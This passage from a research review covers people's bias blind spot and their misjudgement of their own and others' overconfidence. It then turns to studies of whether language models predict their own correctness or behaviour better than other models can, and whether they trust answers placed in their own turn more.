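Pronin's explanation is that people check themselves for bias by looking inward but check others by looking at their behaviour. People don't notice most of their biases, so when they look inward they find only good intentions and conclude that they weren't biased. Pronin's chapter *The Introspection Illusion*, in Zanna's *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009), describes several experiments that test this idea.

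In one of them, Pronin and Kugler told everyone who took the social intelligence test that they had done badly, and recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was valid. The test-takers then rated the test and judged how far their score had biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half of them also heard the recording. The harsher the rating, the more bias observers saw in it (a correlation of 0.48). Test-takers' judgments of their own bias correlated only weakly with how harsh their ratings were (0.17). Hearing the recording made no difference to observers' judgments, though most of them believed it was genuine. The recordings gave them little useful information, because only 3 of the 27 test-takers said anything to suggest that they might be biased.

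Pronin and colleagues also changed what people found when they looked inward. Students at a selective university read about a plan to lower the admission scores of applicants from the north-eastern United States, and 91% of them opposed it. The researchers expected the plan to irritate students from the Northeast, who would then take their irritation as a sign of bias. The experimenter told some students that the questionnaire's purple paper annoyed people. North-easterners who heard this rated themselves as less biased than those who did not, presumably because they blamed the paper for their irritation. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it is hard to explain unless people use their feelings as evidence about their own bias.

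A wish to look good could also produce the blind spot. Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about a wider range of biases, and found that they claimed to be less biased than other travellers only for biases that people rarely notice in themselves. That fits the introspection account. But the hidden biases also tended to look worse, and the size of the claimed advantage correlated more strongly with how bad a bias looked (0.70) than with how hidden it was (0.42). Chandrashekar and colleagues later found that people claimed an advantage even for faults they can easily notice, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking. This advantage was smaller than the one for biases, so introspection may still explain part of the blind spot, but probably not all of it.

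### Seeing more bias than there is

Ratings of this kind have no correct value, so if people give themselves a 5 and their classmates a 6, they may be underrating their own bias, exaggerating their classmates' bias, or both. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) gives several examples of people exaggerating bias in others. Married people overestimated how much their spouses would take credit for good outcomes and avoid blame for bad ones. Students assumed that payment would sway other students' decisions to give blood, although it did not affect their own plans.

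Disagreement also makes people see bias. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), trace part of the blind spot to the fact that other people's judgments sometimes differ from one's own. People who believe they see an issue as it really is will suspect bias in anyone who has the same facts and disagrees. In one study that Pronin cites, American students who opposed the president's decision to invade Iraq thought self-interest had influenced him more than supporters of the decision thought it had. An assessor who reasons this way will call people overconfident when they are sure of something the assessor doubts, regardless of how accurate they have been.

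Judging bias by behaviour can also mislead. The observers in the test-taking experiment saw more bias in harsher ratings, but the test was a sham, and a student who rated it harshly may have noticed that it was poor. Comparing students randomly given good or bad scores can show that scores influence opinions on average, but not that a particular student's opinion was biased.

West and colleagues found that the size of people's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased they actually were, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022). The two should be related if the blind spot reflected real insight into who is biased. Getting people to stop seeing themselves as less biased than others also doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. After Pronin and Kugler had students read an article about how little introspection reveals, the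 students no longer rated themselves as less biased than their classmates. Whether such lessons lead people to correct their judgments was still an open question in Pronin's review.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions creates much of the blind spot. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias and then rate the average person, so they can reasonably agree with what they have just read. The description gives them much less information about themselves, so their self-ratings can vary more. If this is right, ratings of others should be less spread out than self-ratings, and more of them should lie above the middle of the scale. Mandel and colleagues tested this explanation in two experiments with 1,057 people, along with the introspection account and the idea that people with large blind spots really are less biased. The blind spot was strong, and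 the results best supported the wording explanation.

### Most people don't expect others to be overconfident

In *Do You Know That I Am Biased?*, Ludwig and Nafziger (2007) avoided suggesting to participants that anyone was biased. At the University of Bonn, 20 people answered seven hard multiple-choice questions and then estimated how many they had got right. An exact estimate earned 525 tokens (€2.50), and any other estimate earned 30. On average, they overestimated their scores by 1.1 questions.

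Another 20 people saw the questions, without the answers, and the first group's average estimate. They had to choose whether the first group's true average score was more than half a question below this estimate, more than half a question above it, or in between. The right choice paid 1,680 tokens (€8) and a wrong one paid 315. Because there were only two possible payments, participants did best by choosing the option they thought most likely, however they felt about risk. The instructions never mentioned bias or overconfidence.

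About 75% of the second group thought the first group's average estimate was right, and only 15% thought it was too high. When asked to guess the true average, they put it just 0.2 questions below the estimate. Ludwig and Nafziger wondered whether people needed more experience of the task, so they had a new group answer the questions and estimate their own scores before judging the first group. For another group, they also replaced the neutral instructions with ones that used the words "overestimate" and "underestimate".

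| What participants did before judging the first group | Thought its estimates about right | Thought they were too high | Thought they were too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the questions | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Answered the questions | 59% | 24% | 18% |
| Answered the questions and read openly worded instructions | 42% | 32% | 26% |

Each row is based on only 17 to 20 people, and the difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. With the open wording, clearly more people thought the estimates were biased, but nearly as many thought they were too low as too high. Mentioning bias apparently made people expect it without telling them its direction. The descriptions in the blind-spot studies also give the direction, which may be why people in those studies seem so much more aware of others' biases.

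Seeing the answers helped more. Ludwig and Nafziger had another 20 people answer seven tricky questions, each with an obvious answer that was wrong. On average, they thought they had got 4.6 right, but they had got only 1.2. Of the participants who tried the same questions and then saw the correct answers, 91% recognised that the estimates were too high. Even so, they guessed the true average was about 2.9.

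People's views of others were related to their own errors. In the group with openly worded instructions, those who thought others underestimated their scores had overestimated their own by 1.2 questions on average, and those who thought others were about right by 0.75. The only people who had underestimated their own scores, by 0.5 on average, were the roughly six who thought others overestimated. Ludwig and Nafziger's *Beliefs about overconfidence* (2011), the published version of the research, reports the same pattern.

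Ludwig and Nafziger suggest that people who know about overconfidence lower their own estimates, sometimes by too much. A simpler explanation is that some people found the questions harder. They would give themselves a low score and also doubt that others had averaged 3.4, even without any insight into overconfidence. Consistent with this, participants' estimates of their own scores and of the others' true average were closely correlated (0.74). An assessor who calls someone overconfident may therefore be judging how hard the questions were rather than judging the person.

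Most real assessors judge one person rather than a group. Ludwig and Nafziger asked 20 more people to consider every estimate that a single participant could have given, from 0 to 7, and say whether it would be right. For each estimate, at least half thought it would be wrong. But the assessors tended to raise low estimates and lower high ones, which would be roughly the right correction if people's errors were random, with no general tendency towards overconfidence. They also put more trust in people who resembled them, leaving an estimate unchanged 60% of the time when it matched the one they had given for themselves, compared with 22% when it didn't.

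Participants were more generous to themselves than to others. In both groups that answered the hard questions before judging others' average estimate, the most common belief was that one's own estimate was right and the others' average was wrong. This belief is odd because participants had to name their exact score to be right about themselves, while the group's average only had to be within half a question, and individual errors partly cancel out in an average.

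### Estimating one's own score and a stranger's

Ludwig and Nafziger's participants overestimated others as well as themselves. In *An Unlucky Feeling* (Grossman and Owens, 2011), only people's estimates of their own scores were clearly too high. Participants in California took a ten-question quiz of Mensa puzzles. Some estimated their own score, and the rest estimated the score of another participant chosen at random. They gave their estimates before the quiz, after it and again after getting feedback, each time dividing 100% among the possible scores from 0 to 10. The feedback was the true score with a random error of up to two points in either direction, and participants knew this.

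| Average overestimate, in questions | Own score | Stranger's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the quiz | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| After the quiz | 1.14 | −0.23 |
| After feedback | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Although participants were too optimistic about themselves, they estimated their own scores more accurately than a stranger's before they got feedback. After the first quiz, the average squared error was 6.0 for their own scores and 11.4 for the stranger's, because they had some idea of how well they had done but knew nothing about the stranger. The feedback was equally informative about both, and it reduced the errors to 3.7 and 4.2. On the second quiz, estimates of the stranger's score were more accurate after feedback, with an error of 2.8 against 3.6 for participants' own scores. An outsider with even a rough record of someone's results can therefore estimate that person's score about as accurately as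 the person can.

Participants thought that the feedback had understated their own score by 0.65 questions on average, although they knew that its errors were random. Grossman and Owens found that most people had started with estimates that were too high and then revised them about as much as they should have, rather than dismissing bad news. The exceptions were people whose feedback was incompatible with what they had believed. Among those estimating their own score, all 12 such people had expected to do better than the feedback allowed, and they revised less than they should have.

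Feedback on their first score did little to change people's expectations for the next quiz. They overestimated their own score by 1.57 questions before the first quiz and by 1.18 before the second. Among people estimating strangers' scores, the overestimate fell from 0.88 to almost zero. Grossman and Owens suggest that people use feedback to revise their view of how they performed, but not of their ability. If so, overconfidence could persist through a long series of disappointing results.

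### Misjudging oneself and misjudging the competition

People who compare themselves with others can misjudge either themselves or the others. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own performance but also wrongly believe they did worse than others. The same person can therefore be overconfident about their score and underconfident about their rank. On easy tasks, people underestimate their performance and wrongly believe they did better than others.

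Engeler and Häubl separated these errors by asking runners, before a mountain race, to predict their own finishing time and the average time. According to the science news site Research2Reality, 48% of the 966 runners expected to beat the average, and 81% of these were right. Of the 52% who expected to be slower than average, 73% were right. About 9% of all runners were thus wrongly optimistic about their position and 14% were wrongly pessimistic. According to IESE Insight's *Overconfident?*, the optimists had mainly misjudged their own times, while the pessimists had predicted their own times fairly accurately but overestimated how fast the others would run.

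Part of the result for the optimists follows from how the groups were defined. Runners counted as wrongly optimistic only if they finished slower than average, so this group will include many people who ran worse than they normally would. By the same reasoning, the pessimists, who all finished faster than average, should have beaten their predictions, but mostly they did not. This makes the finding about them more convincing. Häubl points out in the University of Alberta's *Study offers insight into why some people overestimate their abilities* (2021) that wrongly pessimistic people may not try for a job they could do well.

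### Predicting one's own behaviour and other people's

People may also predict others' behaviour better than their own. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) describes several studies with Epley in which students predicted their own behaviour and that of their peers.

| | Said they would | Predicted for peers | Actually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
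| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

These averages show only bias, the counterpart of overconfidence. Dunning uses the correlation between predictions and behaviour to measure discrimination, or how well the predictions separated students who acted from those who did not. In one of the voting studies, the correlation was 0.51 for students predicting their own behaviour and 0.48 for peers who knew only five facts about them. The students' private knowledge gave them almost no advantage in discrimination, and their bias was much larger.

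Dunning's explanation resembles Pronin's. People predict their own behaviour from their intentions, but they expect circumstances to affect everyone else. In one experiment, students said they would be about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other people to help when alone and 50% to help in a group. The real rates were 50% and 23%. The students predicted the group's effect on others quite well, but overestimated how many people would help by more than 20 percentage points in each case.

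People like to think they would do all of these things. A cynic who expects little of anyone will look perceptive in such studies, but would have been wrong about the blood donors. Culture also affects how accurately people predict their own behavior. At a summer school on Mallorca, children accurately predicted how many sweets their peers would give away. Those from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer than they had predicted for themselves, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted.

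Whether people judge themselves better than others do may depend on the trait being judged. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Vazire proposes that people are the better judges of their own inner traits, such as anxiety and optimism, because others struggle to judge thoughts and feelings. Others who know them well are better judges of visible behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are, because people find it hard to see their own behaviour objectively. Overconfidence involves both an inner feeling of certainty and a record of how often someone turns out to be right, which others can count, perhaps more reliably than the person does.

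Knowing someone well does not guarantee good calibration, though. Dunning cites research in which roommates and parents predicted more accurately than the student how long the student's romance would last. Yet Vallone and colleagues found that students were no less overconfident about their roommates than about themselves. A roommate can make better predictions than the person concerned and still be too sure of them. People learn a lot about someone by living with them, but they don't necessarily learn how often their own predictions about that person are right.

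### When miscalibration is not irrational

Even a reliable record of someone's mistakes may not show that they were unreasonable. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people who respond rationally to their evidence can often be miscalibrated. If someone is 80% confident in each of their answers but only 60% are right, their confidence could still have been rational.

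The usual inference depends on a link between being rational and being right. Suppose that an assessor knows nothing about an answer $q$ except that $t$ is the rational confidence to have in it, given the answerer's evidence. It makes sense for the assessor to defer to this figure:

$$P(q \mid \text{rational confidence in } q = t) = t$$

The assessor should then expect 80% of the answers that deserve 80% confidence to be right, but only if the assessor knows nothing else that bears on the answers. An assessor who learns that the questions were unusually hard should expect fewer to be right, even if the answerer is perfectly rational.

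A well-calibrated person can look overconfident or underconfident on a single quiz. Suppose that three quarters of quizzes are ordinary ones, on which a person's hunches are right 90% of the time, and one quarter are misleading ones, on which they are right only 50% of the time. Someone who can't tell which kind of quiz they are taking should have $0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 80\%$ confidence in each hunch. They will then look overconfident by 30 points on a misleading quiz and underconfident by 10 on an ordinary one. Adding more questions to the same quiz won't correct this, because the new questions will be of the same kind. The person's calibration will look right only over many different quizzes.

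Ludwig and Nafziger used tricky questions much like the misleading quiz, and they do not treat the larger overestimates on those questions as evidence of a stronger bias. They mention Gigerenzer's claim that overconfidence would disappear if researchers chose questions at random, but cite Brenner and colleagues as having shown that it does not. Difficulty alone also cannot easily explain Grossman and Owens's results, because people taking the same quizzes overestimated their own scores but not strangers' scores. However, Grossman and Owens do not rule out that rational people could have made such estimates.

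Dorst proposes working out how far a rational person in the same position would deviate from perfect calibration, and comparing people's actual performance with that. Anyone who accuses another person of overconfidence would need to make a similar comparison, which requires knowing what evidence the person had and whether the questions were typical of those the person usually faces. Knowing the right answers makes this harder, because a question can then look easy or like an obvious trick.

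Listeners do not always hold overconfidence against people. *Social Responses to Miscalibration* (Wallmueller and Lawson, 2023) cites one study in which people lost out when their overconfidence was revealed and another in which they benefited. To decide how far to trust an adviser, a listener needs only a record of the adviser's answers to similar questions. The listener can use that record to correct the adviser's stated confidence, even if the adviser reasoned perfectly well.

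## Does a language model know something about its own correctness that other models cannot see?

Asking a language model how sure it is makes most sense if the model has information about its answer that nobody else has. A person who answers a question with "1869" may remember guessing, and a model may likewise retain some trace of how it reached its answer. If that trace is useful, the model should predict its own successes and failures better than an equally capable model can. Researchers have found little or no advantage of this kind on ordinary sets of questions. The best evidence for private information comes from factual questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

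### Knowing the answer and knowing oneself

Many current ways of getting confidence estimates from models go back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). This paper from the AI company Anthropic studied two judgments, using models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the first, a model proposes an answer, reads it back and says whether it is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". It was well calibrated once the models had seen some examples of the task, and it improved when they also read several of their other attempts at the same question. But any knowledgeable model could make this judgment about any answer. Kadavath and colleagues point out that their models could not even tell their own words from words someone else had supplied.

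The second judgment, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it gives any answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to make this estimate from a record of its own right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the biggest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. It gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and a 78% chance when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

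A model could predict its own correctness fairly well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test whether models do more than this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. Only A answered 650 of the test questions correctly, and only B answered another 826 correctly. Model A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 41% on the first set and 48% on the second. General difficulty can't explain this pattern, because it would push both models' estimates in the same direction.

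Even so, A may have learned from its record that it is good at football questions and bad at opera questions, which an outsider could also learn from that record. We can conclude that A has private information only if it judges its own correctness better than an outsider who has seen the same record.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained both models on A's record, and then on B's. Both models predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own success better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846.

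One such comparison is not enough, because one model may be a better predictor in general. If $S_{XY}$ is the AUROC when model $X$ predicts the success of model $Y$, averaging the two comparisons cancels out differences in general skill:

$$\text{self-advantage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{AA}-S_{BA})+(S_{BB}-S_{AB})\big]$$

For A and B this comes to only 0.013.

### Larger models predicting each other

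Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, using MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained each model on about 10,000 of its own graded answers and, separately, on about 10,000 of the other's. They then asked the trained models whether a named model had answered, or would answer, each of about 3,500 new questions correctly, and used the probability of "yes" as the measure of confidence.

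Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so an assessor that always predicted success would have done about as well as either. AUROC is more informative here, because an assessor that gives every question the same confidence scores only 0.5.

| Assessor | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, answer shown | Llama's success, answer shown |
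|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

An assessor that sees the answer can check it against its own knowledge. This helped Qwen, the stronger model on these questions, much more than it helped Llama. Qwen's AUROC for judging whether Llama answered correctly rose from 0.753 to 0.875 once it saw the answers, while Llama's rose only from 0.747 to 0.788. Qwen's improvement can't come from self-knowledge, because it was judging Llama's answers.

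Even without the answer, a model that finds a question easy can predict that others will too, which may be why Qwen stayed slightly ahead in predicting Llama's success. Llama's AUROC was 0.031 below Qwen's for predicting Qwen's success but only 0.006 below for predicting Llama's own. This would fit a small amount of self-knowledge in addition to Qwen's greater general skill. But with this many test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.009, so chance could also explain the difference between the two gaps.

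Xiao and colleagues ran similar tests on smaller models. Applying the formula above to their results and to those for A and B gives these self-advantages:

| Models | Question only | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.013 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | 0.013 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | 0.009 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | – |

All four values in the question-only column are positive, but they are tiny, and three of them come from the same exam questions and some of the same models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. An advantage of 0.01 would rarely matter when choosing an assessor, since Qwen gained ten times as much from seeing Llama's answers.

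The negative values suggest that, once an answer has been given, the model that produced it may judge its correctness slightly less accurately than another model would. A likely reason is that a model that gets a fact wrong will often repeat the mistake when it checks its answer, while another model may not make it. Repeated mistakes would put the first model at a disadvantage even without ownership bias.

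Further training might overwrite whatever a model knows about itself, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without it. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, including its own. But its AUROC was lowest for its own answers, at 0.794, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 for the others. Mistral-7B was the worst judge overall. It did best on its own answers, but every other model also did best on Mistral's answers. On average, self-prediction scored 0.009 lower than cross-prediction. These results led Xiao and colleagues to train correctness models on the records of many models at once.

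### Looking for private signals inside the model

A model's internal states may contain information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, asked six models how confident they were in their answers to trivia questions. For LLaMA 2 13B, predictions based on these ratings of whether an answer was right were correct 60% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common outcome. A classifier that used signals from the model's intermediate layers was correct 78% of the time. But another model's internal states might have predicted LLaMA's success just as well.

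Ashuach and colleagues made that comparison with three models of similar size: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model the same questions and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from its own hidden states or from another model's. Three of the question sets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics.

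They think of a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ as having two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{z}_{\text{public}} \oplus \mathbf{z}_{\text{private}}$$

The public part describes the question, such as its topic, and any model that reads the question can represent it. The private part reflects what happens inside one model, such as whether it has recalled a fact. If only the public part helps predict success, an outside model with good representations should predict success as well as the model itself does.

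On the full sets of questions, classifiers that used other models' hidden states predicted a model's success about as well as classifiers that used its own. Gemma was a partial exception. Its own hidden states predicted its success on factual questions better than any other model's did, by about 0.02 in AUROC. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so Gemma probably represents questions well in general, which would help in predicting any model's success.

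Ashuach and colleagues trained the classifiers on all questions. Because agreement between models can hide private information, they also tested the classifiers on only the questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, each of the three models' own classifiers did better than the best outside one on all three factual question sets. They had no such advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the outside classifiers mostly did better, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

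Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%. This is not five points of AUROC but the share of the remaining room for improvement that a model's own classifier closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

They also repeated the analysis with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both predicting its correctness and using it as an outside source for predicting the correctness of other models. The statistically significant advantages were then only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers, and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layers. The advantage on factual questions became less consistent on Mintaka, one of the three factual datasets, but held for all four models on the other two.

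For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage was 0.034, which closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. These figures imply that the best outside classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own scored about 0.53. Even at the best layers, no classifier with a significant advantage scored above about 0.59. A model's private signals are therefore weak predictors of which of these disputed questions it will get right.

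The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. We would expect this if the private signal came from recalling facts, since each model has memorised different ones. In mathematics, difficulty may depend mostly on the problem itself, which is available to every model.

Much of the signal seems to come from the names and concepts in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues kept only these, the classifiers retained 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance on the factual sets. On GSM1K, their performance fell to about chance, since words like "savings account" do not show how hard a math problem is.

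### Does testing on disagreements handicap the outsider?

Testing only on questions where two models disagree could make the outside classifier look worse than it is. Suppose two models agree on 80 out of 100 questions, and the outsider's hidden states show perfectly whether the outsider will be right. A classifier trained on all 100 questions will learn to rely on this signal, because it predicts the other model's success 80% of the time. But the classifier will be wrong on all 20 disagreements.

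A model could therefore beat the outsider on disagreements even if its hidden states held only public information. Real signals are much weaker than in this example, but the bias would still make the advantage look larger than it is.

Ashuach and colleagues considered a different objection, that disputed questions are harder and that this favours a model's own classifier. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of classifier equally, yet the outside ones got worse by more. But the same result would occur if selecting disputed questions put only the outside classifiers at a disadvantage.

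The mathematics results are a better defence. The same selection produced no advantage there, so choosing disagreements doesn't automatically make the outsider lose. But this doesn't show how large the factual advantage is. If hidden states contain little private information about mathematics, the selection couldn't put the outsider at a disadvantage there, even if it does on factual questions.

Testing only on questions where two models disagree can also push a model's own classifier below chance. In the extended analysis of MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, the reported figures imply that Llama's own classifier and the best outside one both had an AUROC of roughly 0.4 on these questions. This could happen when one model is much stronger than the other. If they disagree on an easy question, the weaker model is probably wrong, so signs that a question is easy would predict the weaker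 model's failure rather than its success.

The factual result is still good evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, or at least something that a simple classifier can't extract from another model's states. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of A and B also supports this, and the selection did not put an outsider at a disadvantage there because each model estimated only its own chances. But the models' estimates could reflect their records as well as private information. For practical purposes, a more useful test is whether a model's hidden states add anything to what an outsider can already see.

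The evidence on that test is weak. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper suggests this is because the correctness of an answer depends partly on the world, whereas the model itself determines whether it refuses a question, so its hidden states must reflect that decision.

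*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states predict success before it has stated its answer. After the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of a response, a classifier using the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for one using the words of the prompt and response. A fine-tuned language model made better predictions from the same text than the word-based classifier, and across different questions the hidden states did not outperform every text-based predictor. The hidden states still helped tell apart two answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty can't explain because it is the same for both.

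### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model may know what it is going to say without knowing whether it is right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) studied only whether models know what they will say. They asked models, for example, what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They trained two models on the same tens of thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new kinds of prompts.

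Here the advantage of self-prediction was large. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6% accuracy. More training did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

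The self-predictions also changed when the model's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without giving it any description of its new behaviour. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" could work out, without writing it down, that it would answer "Fuji", and then give the "u". Models can't work out a whole story in one such step, which would explain why they failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story.

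Simulation alone does not reveal whether the simulated answer is correct. A model that would wrongly date the Suez Canal to 1859 can predict that answer and still rate it as correct. Simulation could still help if, as Binder and colleagues suggest it might, a model can detect how its probability is spread over possible answers and report high confidence when one answer has most of it. That signal would reflect the model's own uncertainty, but another model might well be uncertain about the same questions.

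The advantage also disappeared on a task closer to judging reliability. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Later studies with similar designs have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's responses. Neither model predicted its own responses better than the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared explanations and did find an advantage. A model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting that model's behaviour than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to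 its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning.

Another explanation for a self-prediction advantage is that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes work by Song and colleagues on judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, in which similarity between models largely accounted for the advantage. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that when a model appears to know its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, a different model can infer it equally well from the same prompt and text. Kadavath and colleagues' models A and B were a good choice for testing self-knowledge because their common design left less room for general differences between them.

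Researchers also disagree about what kind of self-knowledge simulation would show. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that simulation would give a model information that others lack. But they argue that real introspection also requires the model to represent its own state as a state, for instance by recognising that it guessed an answer. A model can simulate its answer without doing this. The distinction matters for theories of machine self-awareness, but it matters less to someone choosing an assessor, who only needs to know whether the model's confidence is more accurate than an outsider's.

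Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted these labels as well as the models did. Information taken from inside a model is therefore not necessarily private, since an outsider may be able to work it out from the question.

### What newer models can predict about themselves

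The tests that compared self-prediction with cross-prediction of correctness used no models newer than 2025. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, along with six smaller models. They asked about rates of behaviour, such as how often a model would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of many exam subjects, rather than about single answers. They then correlated the predicted rates with the actual rates.

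When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24 on average. The correlation was 0.28 when the researchers instead asked about "capable AI agents in general". In another comparison, a model's answers about itself matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The three newer models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the results were too uncertain to rule out a small one.

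One of the nine evaluations concerned capability, and the models largely agreed on which subjects were hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. A model's performance correlated at 0.83 with the average performance of the other models and at 0.43 with its own predictions. With so little variation specific to each model, even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have shown it. The same problem led Ashuach and colleagues to look at disagreements.

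Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on their own past behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

Stronger models may still be good at judging their own answers. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, finds that recent frontier models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and use it to make decisions, though the results differ between factual and reasoning questions. A model could do this using only signs of difficulty that are also available to other models. To find out whether the newest models also have private information, researchers would need to compare them with other equally capable models on individual answers. Ashuach and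 colleagues' version of this test also requires access to hidden states, which for closed models normally only the developers have.

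## Does a model become more confident when the same answer is presented as its own?

A model may judge its own answer differently from an outsider because of where the answer appears, as well as because of private information. A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's, and learns to treat the assistant's turns as its own words. Researchers can write any text into either turn, so they can present the same answer as the model's own or as the user's and compare how the model judges it. In most such experiments, models are more confident in an answer, or less likely to criticise it, when it appears in their own turn. Results differ on whether this effect depends on the model having written the answer, and few studies measure whether it makes confidence less informative.

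### Moving an answer to the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this on six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used four-option questions from MMLU. In one version, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn contains an answer such as "B", and the user then asks how confident the model is. In the other version, a single user message contains the question, the same answer and the request for a confidence rating. The researchers supplied the answer in both versions, so the model never generated it.

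The researchers measured confidence in three ways. The first was P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the second, the model gave a percentage. For the third, it chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The models rated all four options for every question.

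| Measure of confidence | Average rise when the answer was the model's own | ECE (own, user's) | Brier score (own, user's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.288, 0.190 | 0.297, 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.608, 0.429 | 0.547, 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.268 | 0.501, 0.240 | 0.433, 0.181 |

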